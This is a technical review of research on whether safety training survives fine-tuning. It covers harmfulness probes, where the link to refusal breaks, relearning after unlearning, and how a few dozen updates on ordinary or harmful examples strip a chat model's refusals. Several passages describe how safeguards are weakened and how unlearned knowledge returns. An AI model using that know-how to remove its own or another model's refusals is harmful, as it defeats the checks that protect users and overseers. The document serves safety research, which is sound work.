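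The probes at the template's last token may also be detecting a coming refusal rather than harmfulness. A safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a probe fitted to separate the two groups can rely on either signal. Cao and colleagues tested this on harmless requests that sound harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The probes at the template's last token flagged 47 to 83 percent of them, and the probes at the request's last token flagged 1 to 6 percent. (The probes at the request's last token also caught only 27 to 51 percent of harmful requests from new sources, compared with 97 to 99 percent at the template's last token.) The correlation of −0.87 is less surprising given this result, because both of its terms partly measure how inclined the model is to refuse.

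Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token, so the change at the template's last token may cause the weaker refusal or only accompany it.

### What pretraining already supplies

The main objection to reading these results as evidence that safety training survives is that models can recognise harmful requests before that training begins. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pretrained models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained models, and later training did not systematically improve the separation.

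The later training did strengthen the connection to refusal. Every layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the hidden state. Weng and colleagues measured how much each addition shifted the hidden state towards tokens typical of refusals and away from tokens typical of compliance. They subtracted the average shift on harmless requests from the average shift on harmful ones.

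This difference, summed over all layers, grew in the MLPs of all 18 pairs and in the attention parts of 12. It also moved towards the output. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contributions before the later training and 64 percent afterwards. The pretrained models did not get the chat template in this comparison, but the MLPs' contribution also grew in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues retested on identical input.

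In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well probes work before safety training. Probes on three pretrained models had an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 on their safety-trained versions. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846. After the researchers fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, frozen probes still scored between 0.750 and 0.995. They attribute the separation that remained to pretraining.

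Pretrained and chat models even store the distinction between safe and unsafe requests in a similar way. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. However, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, so they partly detect alarming wording.

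Such transfer is common but not universal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds it in three of four model families. In the fourth, Gemma 3, the direction turned by 73 degrees between the pretrained and the chat model. The pretrained model's direction then detected 18 percent of harmful requests, down from 75 percent.

Pretrained models refuse some harmful requests, so researchers can compute a refusal direction for them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes this direction, and that the pretrained model's direction has only a limited effect on the post-trained model.

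Hess and colleagues' before-and-after comparison suggests that safety training adds little at the request's last token, so benign fine-tuning has little safety training to erase there. Cao and colleagues' result at that token therefore can't show that anything from safety training survived fine-tuning.

The template's last token is a better place to look for what safety training added, but Cao and colleagues fitted probes only to chat models, so their results lack a pretrained baseline. Suppose a probe's $d'$ at this token is 8 in the safety-trained model, and a refit probe's $d'$ is 5.4 after benign fine-tuning, a retention of 0.67. If $d'$ was 5 in the pretrained model on the same input, fine-tuning removed almost 90 percent of what safety training added. If it was 2, fine-tuning removed a little over 40 percent.

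For a developer who wants to repair the model, whether the surviving recognition can still trigger refusal matters more than where it came from. Weng and colleagues found evidence that recognition does trigger refusal in ordinary chat models. They recorded the outputs of some attention parts while a model processed a harmful request, then inserted them while it processed a matching harmless one. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When they also reset the MLPs in selected later layers to their original outputs, refusals fell back to 16. The same swap had no effect on Qwen3.5 9B, which refused 29 of the 100 either way. They did not repeat the test on models that had stopped refusing.

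### Where the link to refusal breaks

If a fine-tuned model recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them, something between recognition and refusal must have changed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) locate that change in the last layers. They gave a chat model extra refusal training on about 10,000 harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Afterwards, it answered many harmful requests. They compared the model before and after the Alpaca fine-tuning using a logit lens, activation patching and the Fisher matrix.

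A logit lens applies the model's final normalization and readout to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues compared the highest-scoring refusal token with the highest-scoring compliance token at each layer. Before the benign fine-tuning, the refusal token scored higher in the late layers. Afterwards, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the refusal scores never exceeded them.

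Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives and that compliance overrides it. This is more direct evidence about what happens to safety training than a harmfulness probe provides, because it concerns refusal itself. But it also needs a pretrained baseline, and the study's baseline is instead a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. Weng and colleagues, who use a similar measure, warn that lists of refusal tokens may pick up a model's habits of phrasing.

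### Patching the final layer

To find out which layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt through both versions of the model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the earlier model's, at the position where the answer begins, and let the remaining layers run. If $m$ is the final margin of refusal over compliance, the effect of the patch is

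$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{earlier}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it restored the whole margin. The effect grew with depth and reached 0.969 at the final layer, so Guo and colleagues call that layer the dominant cause of the change in behaviour.

But a patch at the final layer should restore nearly everything, because only the final normalization and the readout come after it. If fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, the patched model would compute exactly the same scores as the earlier one, and the effect would be 1 even if all the damage were in the first layer. The figure of 0.969 therefore can't show where the damage is. Lee and colleagues use a final-layer patch only as a ceiling for judging patches at other layers.

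Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the fine-tuned layers above them must still process the restored state. Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden states at every prompt token and continued to do so as the model wrote its answer. In a 32-layer Llama model fine-tuned on harmful examples, patching at layer 15 restored refusal to at least half of the ceiling. The fine-tuned layers above could therefore still produce refusals when they received the restored states.

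Guo and colleagues patched a single position, so the later layers could still use altered states at the other tokens. This may be why their effect grew so late. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data. In Cao and colleagues' benign runs, the models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the network, which also suggests the change begins well before the final layer.

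### Sharpness and the probability of refusing

Guo and colleagues' account of why refusal is fragile rests on the Fisher matrix. Take a harmful prompt $x_i$ with a refusal $y_i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ with respect to the weights in one part of the model. This gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect the refusal's log-probability. Their version of the matrix averages over $N$ such prompts:

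$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top.$$

Its largest eigenvalue, which they call the sharpness, is the average squared slope of the refusals' log-probability in the steepest direction. A high value means that a small change to the weights can have a large effect on refusals.

The matrix for refusals depended on fewer directions than the one for science questions. Its top direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured total, compared with 27 percent for the questions. The extra refusal training lowered sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one MLP matrix of the final layer, but it kept falling in the middle layers. For the science questions, sharpness in the same matrix rose by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues call the rise for refusals "re-sharpening" and argue that refusal depends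 on a narrow route through the last MLPs, which benign fine-tuning easily disrupts.

However, sharpness defined this way also depends on how probable the refusals are. For a model that only chooses between refusing, with probability $p$, and complying, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to its two output scores is $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$, which has squared length $2(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of refusing | Squared gradient | Relative to $p = 0.99$ |
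|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0200 | 100 times |
| 0.967 | 0.0022 | 11 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Raising the probability of refusing from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the squared gradient a hundredfold, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.967 multiplies the squared gradient by 11. A rise and then a fall in the probability of refusing could therefore be enough to produce changes of the size that Guo and colleagues report. Their prompts also came from the extra refusal training data, which had taught the model to refuse exactly those prompts. The small rise for science questions fits this explanation too, because the model's accuracy on them fell far less than its refusals did.

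The pattern across layers is harder to explain this way. A less probable refusal produces a larger error signal at the output, which training would pass back to every layer. But sharpness fell in the middle of the network and rose only near the end, so some of the re-sharpening may be a real change in the late layers. Comparing refusals that are equally probable under both versions of the model would help separate the two explanations.

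Guo and colleagues also point out that a few safety examples can restore refusals. This is easier to explain if fine-tuning disrupted the link to refusal than if it erased what the model needs in order to refuse. But Lee and colleagues found that repairs that work after light damage can fail after heavier damage, so these examples of recovery don't settle what happens in more severe cases.

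## Relearning speed as a sign of retained knowledge

Relearning a lost ability from a few examples is evidence of retained knowledge only if a model that never had the ability would have needed much more training. A relearning test therefore needs a second model for comparison, and its result depends heavily on which one the researcher picks. The test can detect things that a linear probe misses, because a probe finds only what a linear classifier can read at one layer, while retraining can draw on anything in the weights that makes the old task easier to learn.

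### The savings formula

Let $t_{\text{relearn}}$ be the number of training steps a network needs to get back to some criterion, such as 90 percent accuracy. Let $t_{\text{first}}$ be the number a matched learner needs to reach the same criterion for the first time. Then

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{t_{\text{relearn}}}{t_{\text{first}}}.$$

If the network needs 4 steps and the matched learner needs 10, savings are $1 - 4/10$, or 60 percent. Savings of zero mean the earlier training no longer helps. If the network needs 12 steps, savings are −20 percent, which means the earlier training has made learning harder. Both learners have to train on the same examples with the same settings, because a higher learning rate alone could produce a difference.

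Ebbinghaus could compare the time he took to relearn material with the time he first took to learn it. This rarely works for a language model, which picks up most of its knowledge from scattered passages in pretraining and then relearns it from a short list of examples. Researchers can't tell from the length of pretraining how fast a model without the knowledge would learn that list, so they need to train a separate network for comparison.

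In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut trained a network on a set of associations, then on others that interfered with the first set. When they rehearsed a few of the original associations, the rest of the originals improved too. Each connection in the network had a slowly changing weight and a fast one that decayed towards zero. During rehearsal, the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes from the later learning. Because all the associations shared the same connections, this also helped the ones that had not been rehearsed.

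### Choosing the matched learner

A randomly initialized network is the easiest baseline to set up, but it usually exaggerates savings because it has to learn everything from scratch, including much that the other network never lost.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a bilingual model on English until it stopped writing French. They then retrained it on bilingual text and compared it with a randomly initialized model and one pretrained only on English. The English-only model learned French faster than the random one, presumably because the two languages share much structure. After 1,000 or more steps of English fine-tuning, the bilingual model relearned French almost as slowly as the English-only model learned it.

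Invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose the fine-tuned model needs 380 steps to relearn French.

| Matched learner | Steps to learn French | Savings of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized | 1,000 | 62% |
| Pretrained on English only | 400 | 5% |

Most of the 62 percent comes from knowing English. Fast relearning therefore doesn't prove that a network has stored the specific thing it relearns, because related knowledge can also speed up relearning.

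A network retrained without the data in question is a much better match, because it has learned everything else. For a large language model, though, researchers would have to find every relevant document in the pretraining data and then repeat the pretraining, so they mostly use this baseline with small models.

### Identical outputs, different relearning speeds

A third kind of matched learner is a new network trained to imitate a model that lacks the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of learner to test whether a model that has the knowledge loses it when trained to copy the outputs of a model that doesn't.

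They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the difference was close to zero, and gave a randomly initialized network the same training. They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates.

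The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two at every learning rate. The new imitator learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division as the unwanted ability gave the same pattern. All three models had produced almost the same outputs before the retraining, so it would have been hard to distinguish them by testing their answers. The imitation training can't explain the difference in speed, because the new imitator had also received that training. The advantage must have come from what remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

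The same experiment suggests a way to remove knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then trained a new network to imitate the unlearned model. The new network relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. It had learned only from the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer displayed the ability.

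Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They mixed its weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the old weights intact, and setting it to 1 removes them entirely. A more heavily damaged network takes more training to repair, but it also relearns the unwanted ability more slowly. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

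### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Researchers do not need a matched learner if they test facts that the retraining leaves out. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For knowledge from pretraining, this restored 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues mention one of the cases, in which fine-tuning on questions from unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

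This design rules out that the retraining taught the model the answers. A model that never knew the business facts would still have to guess after any amount of training on chemistry questions. Zheng and colleagues' test with invented biographies worked the same way. They retrained on half of the old questions and tested on the other half. Hinton and Plaut's result suggests that retraining on some items can restore others because they share the same weights.

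When a model does not relearn quickly, the result is harder to interpret. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased concepts such as Harry Potter from two language models, fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about the concept, and then tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25 percent. With earlier erasure methods, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters returned to between 70 and 76 percent. Their own method also edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the model. With this method, retraining raised accuracy only from 29 to 35 percent.

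The edit may have erased the facts. But if it changed how the model processes a word like *Hogwarts*, later layers might still hold facts that the question no longer retrieves. Restoring the original embeddings and repeating the questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Reversible and irreversible unlearning

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define two outcomes by comparing a model's score $E$ at three points: originally ($\theta_0$), after unlearning ($\theta_u$) and after brief retraining ($\theta_r$). Forgetting is reversible if

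$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0),$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0).$$

Their retraining data can include the forgotten texts, so this is a weaker test of retained knowledge than Zheng and colleagues' definition of spurious forgetting or Deeb and Roger's design.

In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters unlearned papers and code through 100 successive requests. The table shows the model's accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning with gradient ascent, and after retraining. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted texts badly.

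| Learning rate | Texts to forget | Texts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the two lower rates, the model looked ruined after unlearning but recovered completely. At the highest rate it didn't recover, and it could no longer handle the texts it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of collapse from a narrower irreversible forgetting, in which only the texts to forget are permanently affected. None of the runs they tabulate for this model showed the narrower kind. After a collapse, failure to relearn is poor evidence about any particular piece of knowledge, because the network might be just as bad at learning anything else.

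The hidden states largely kept their structure when the forgetting was reversible and changed much more when it was not.

Without a matched learner for comparison, the recovered scores on the forgotten texts could partly reflect new learning, and the small rise above the original 78.9 suggests that some of them do. Accuracy on the texts the model was meant to keep is better evidence. It fell from 65.5 to 50.9 percent after a single unlearning request at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and retraining only on the forgotten texts brought it back to 65.5. This shows that a general ability had survived, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the individual forgotten texts had.

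### Five pictures of the forgotten class

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) includes the retrained baseline that Xu and colleagues lacked. Yong and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes, then used several methods to make it unlearn the aeroplane class. For comparison, they trained ten networks without any aeroplane pictures. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on five aeroplane pictures and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) each needed to recognise 90 percent of new aeroplane pictures. They also fitted a linear probe to the hidden states before this fine-tuning.

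| Network | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without aeroplanes | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 75% | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

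All four unlearned networks had looked successful by the usual test, recognising practically no aeroplanes and at least 96 percent of everything else. Applied to the midpoint of each range, the savings formula gives about 35 percent for SSD and 66 percent for POUR-D. These estimates are rough because each comes from only two or three runs and leaves out the runs that never recovered.

SCRUB would have the highest savings, about 90 percent, but that figure is not good evidence of retained knowledge, because a network can get every aeroplane right by calling every picture an aeroplane. The zero accuracy on the other nine classes, shown in the last column, is consistent with this explanation. So is the probe result, which showed no more information about aeroplanes than in networks that had never trained on them. Even the networks trained without aeroplanes lost much of their accuracy on other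 classes, so their recovery may also be partly due to a bias towards the new label.

For Amnesiac, the probe and relearning results conflict in the opposite direction. The probe read aeroplanes from its hidden states far better than from those of the retrained networks, yet no run recovered within the allotted training. Its hidden states for aeroplanes were also arranged very differently from those of the retrained networks, with a CKA score of 0.09, compared with 0.80 among the retrained networks. Information that a new classifier can easily read can therefore still be hard for the network to use again after training on five examples.

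### Similar wording matters more than similar topic

Whether an old ability comes back at all can depend on the retraining data. In benign relearning, a model recovers forgotten content while training on data that doesn't contain it. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that data on the same topic works best. Yoon and colleagues found that the data sets in that comparison differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and counted its best result, most of the advantage of same-topic data disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum"-style filler text worked about as well as passages about the character.

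Yoon and colleagues then tested the effects of topic and wording separately. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the first set brought back none of the forgotten names, even though they appeared in its questions. Retraining on the second set restored names within a few updates without mentioning any of them.

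Nearly all the answers open with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had lowered the probability of this phrase more than that of the names. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 percent of the time. The unlearning was shallow in that it mainly affected the first words of the answer. Training on questions of the same form made that opening probable again, and the model then completed it with the names.

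Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning forced the training to act on the names. After 50 or more steps of this unlearning, neither supplying the opening nor retraining on similar questions brought any names back. With the original questions, however, two methods borrowed from safety training did especially badly: teaching the model to say it didn't know, and preference tuning. Both stopped the model from giving the names sooner than gradient ascent did, but a few steps of retraining on similar questions restored almost all of them.

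These recoveries are good evidence that the names were still stored, because the retraining data couldn't have supplied them. But a researcher who used only the same-author data would have concluded that the names were gone. The result also depends on how retraining changes the weights, since Yoon and colleagues found that low-rank retraining brought names back faster than retraining the full model.

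### Savings for a single fact

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it remembers that fact, or because it has seen the name, the answer or the type of question before. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these explanations with 576 invented facts, such as that a thing called Myrorak has zoridium as its element. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned about each fact in one of three ways:

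| History | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Something else about Myrorak, and that another thing's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou rotated the facts among the histories across copies, so that the same fact could be compared under different histories. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without seeing the old ones again. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each copy the correct fact.

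Copies that had once learned the fact picked it up faster than the control copies in all three repetitions of the experiment. Averaged over checkpoints in the first 16 steps, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.18 more. Wrong answers gave no such head start, so practice at answering the question doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In terms of training steps, having learned the fact saved about 0.7 of a step. An entirely new fact took about four, so Zhou puts the saving at 18 percent. (This differs slightly from the savings formula, because Zhou measures the steps saved against the control copies but divides by the time for new facts.)

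The effect is small, and it applies to facts that the model had only partly forgotten. Before relearning began, the copies that had learned a fact still gave the correct answer a somewhat higher probability. The effect remained when Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment relied partly on extrapolation. Zhou also tried to remove the difference by overwriting the facts at a higher learning rate. This made the copies' scores similar only because it ruined their ability to predict text, much like the collapse in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

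The measurement also has a ceiling effect. Immediately after the model learned the facts, the same calculation gave a large negative value because the correct answers were already so probable that relearning could barely improve them. Comparing improvements alone can therefore rank the model that remembers the most last for retention.

### Suppression that slows relearning

Luo and colleagues' experiment with a four-level artificial grammar is a clear example of the opposite problem. After fine-tuning had stopped their network from using the deleted rules, they retrained it on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 percent of the rules it used at each level, close to the original 50 percent. In one run of the experiment, they did this from many points in the fine-tuning and compared the results with a randomly initialized network.

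When retraining began after the behaviour had disappeared but before the hidden states had changed, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than the random network learned them, and its advantage was larger at higher levels. But at the lowest level, where the rules produce the tokens themselves, the fine-tuned network was slower than the random network from every starting point, even when a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly.

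A randomly initialized network learns the lowest rules within very few steps, so earlier knowledge can save little time on them. The fine-tuned network also has to undo the suppression it learned in fine-tuning. For example, if a token should appear with a probability of one in six, a network that assigns equal probability to all 24 tokens has to raise that token's log-odds by about 1.5. If fine-tuning had pushed the probability down to one in a million, the increase would have to be about 12, or eight times as large.

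Relearning slowed at every level as fine-tuning went on, starting before the hidden states deteriorated. Luo and colleagues found that the deleted rules were becoming steadily less probable during that period. Strong suppression of intact knowledge can therefore slow relearning, so slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. When they started from the end of fine-tuning, after the representations had gone, the network was slower than the random network at the lower three levels and faster only at the top.

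A fairer comparison would give the matched learner the same suppression training. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this by training a new network to imitate the oracle on both Korean and English text. In a test of harmful abilities, the matched learner would be a model that never acquired the ability but had the same refusal training. Otherwise, a model that relearns slowly because of a strong habit of refusing could be wrongly judged to lack the knowledge.

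## How quickly refusal is lost and regained

Researchers have often measured how quickly a chat model loses and regains its refusals, but they have rarely compared it with a model that never had refusal training. Without that comparison, a quick recovery may show only that refusing is easy to learn. The experiments do show how much refusal a customised model can lose in a few dozen weight updates. Some details of the recoveries also suggest that retraining teaches much of the refusal anew.

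### A hundred ordinary examples

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a developer's safety training. They compromised a GPT model by training it on ten harmful examples, five times each, for less than $0.20, according to *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safety even when nobody intends it to.

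Guo and colleagues measured how little ordinary data it takes for a model to stop refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 |
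|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

The jump from 6.2 to 75.4 percent took only 25 updates, because the researchers made five passes through the 100 examples in batches of 20. Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.6 points, and after 5,000 examples the model scored barely better than guessing. So these runs don't show refusal disappearing while other abilities stay intact, although refusal did decline more than general knowledge at first.

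LoRA avoided nearly all of the early damage, even at four times the learning rate. With 5,000 examples it no longer protected Llama's refusals, so it seems to delay the loss more than prevent it. The kind of refusal training made little difference. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama further refusal training with preference tuning, its compliance with harmful requests fell to zero, then rose to 67.0 percent after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

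How much refusal a model seems to lose also depends on the benchmark. On StrongREJECT, the original Llama model complied with 55 percent of the harmful requests. Extra training on about 10,000 refusals cut this to 10 percent, and training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 53 percent. By this measure, the Alpaca training only undid the extra refusal training. On HEx-PHI, the original model complied with 6.2 percent of the requests. The extra refusal training cut this to 0, and the Alpaca training then raised it to 59.6 percent, far above the original rate.

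### Training settings and the choice of examples

Guo and colleagues used a fairly high learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, for full fine-tuning. By their account, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that aggressive training settings do much to destabilise safety. If so, some of the reported fragility comes from how researchers fine-tune rather than from the safety training itself.

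Results from training at a lower learning rate also suggest that the learning rate affects how much refusal is lost. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same two chat models on 3,000 random Dolly examples at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Harmful compliance rose from 3.2 to 9.8 percent for Llama and from 2.1 to 12.7 percent for Qwen. Guo and colleagues' models reached 66.9 and 73.6 percent after training on only 100 Dolly examples. The two studies used different harmful requests, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

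Bach and colleagues also found that some ordinary examples weaken refusal more than others. They ranked the Dolly examples by the size of the gradient each produced, which measures how strongly it would change the weights. Training Llama on the top fifth raised harmful compliance to 15.1 percent, while training on a fifth from the middle of the ranking raised it to 4.9 percent. The examples with large gradients often had very short answers, unlike the wordy answers a chat model gives, so some of the damage may come from forcing the model to change its style suddenly.

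Choosing examples carefully helped much less in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A common explanation for the loss of refusals is that a few unusual examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful training data would. Guo and colleagues therefore picked the 100 Alpaca examples that pushed the weights least in that direction. Llama's harmful compliance still rose to 52.7 percent, or 66.7 percent with a second ranking method, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples. At these settings, almost any 100 examples will seriously weaken refusals.

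### Safety tasks compared with other tasks

Refusal might also be unusually fragile. Ung and colleagues tested this with three safety tasks and three question-answering tasks on science or common sense. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to criticism after saying something offensive. They trained a pretrained model on each safety task paired with each question-answering task, in both orders, with about the same number of examples for most tasks.

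In all nine pairs, the model lost more of the first task when that was the safety task than when it was the other one. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for the others. Losses within a task also varied between groups of people. In one pair, accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell 10 points more for the worst-affected group than on average.

To explain the difference, Ung and colleagues looked at how steeply the loss on the first task rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If $H$ is the matrix that describes this curvature and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the second task, then

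$$L_A(\theta_{AB}) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $\rho(H)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Forgetting can therefore be severe because the curvature is high or because the weights have moved far. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound, which fits the evidence that a higher learning rate does more harm. (The approximation holds only for small changes.) Curvature accounted for 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting, but across only six tasks.

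The safety task with low curvature, responding to criticism, lost at most 4.4 points, so a task isn't fragile just because it concerns safety. Pretraining may also explain part of the gap. It covers a great deal of school science, and later training on something else is unlikely to remove all of that knowledge. It may include far fewer examples of recognising when a question about a stereotype has no answer. If so, performance on the safety tasks depended more on the new training and could fall further.

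None of the three tasks involves refusing requests. Guo and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Llama on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent, a much smaller change than the loss of refusals after the same Alpaca training.

### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that later training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the alignment dataset. (Alignment here means training a model to follow human intentions, including by refusing.)

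They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, and the weaker one stretches further. Let $|D|$ be the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ the change in how far the model's predictions are from it. Then

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}|\,\Delta_{\text{alignment}}.$$

If the pretraining dataset is 100,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data should change 100,000 times as much.

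The derivation treats the model as a compression scheme fitted to the pretraining data, the alignment data and the new data all at once, so a small dataset has little influence. But fine-tuning happens in sequence, and the model usually sees none of the old data while it learns the new. The new data can then have an influence far out of proportion to their quantity, so the theorem is at best a loose guide to what fine-tuning does.

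In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during one round of fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. However, the two directions used different target answers, and the earlier version's answers may simply have been easier to predict. Some of the gaps were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

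The second experiment tested the prediction that models with more alignment training revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained copies of two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The copies with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell more quickly and ended up lower. In each case the decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The early decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

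### Does more refusal training lead to a faster loss?

Guo and colleagues provide a rough test of this prediction, because they fine-tuned both the ordinary chat models and copies that had received extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before the ordinary fine-tuning, every copy with extra training had a harmful compliance of zero on HEx-PHI. The table shows harmful compliance after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples.

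| Model and fine-tuning | No extra refusal training | 256 extra examples | About 10,000 extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
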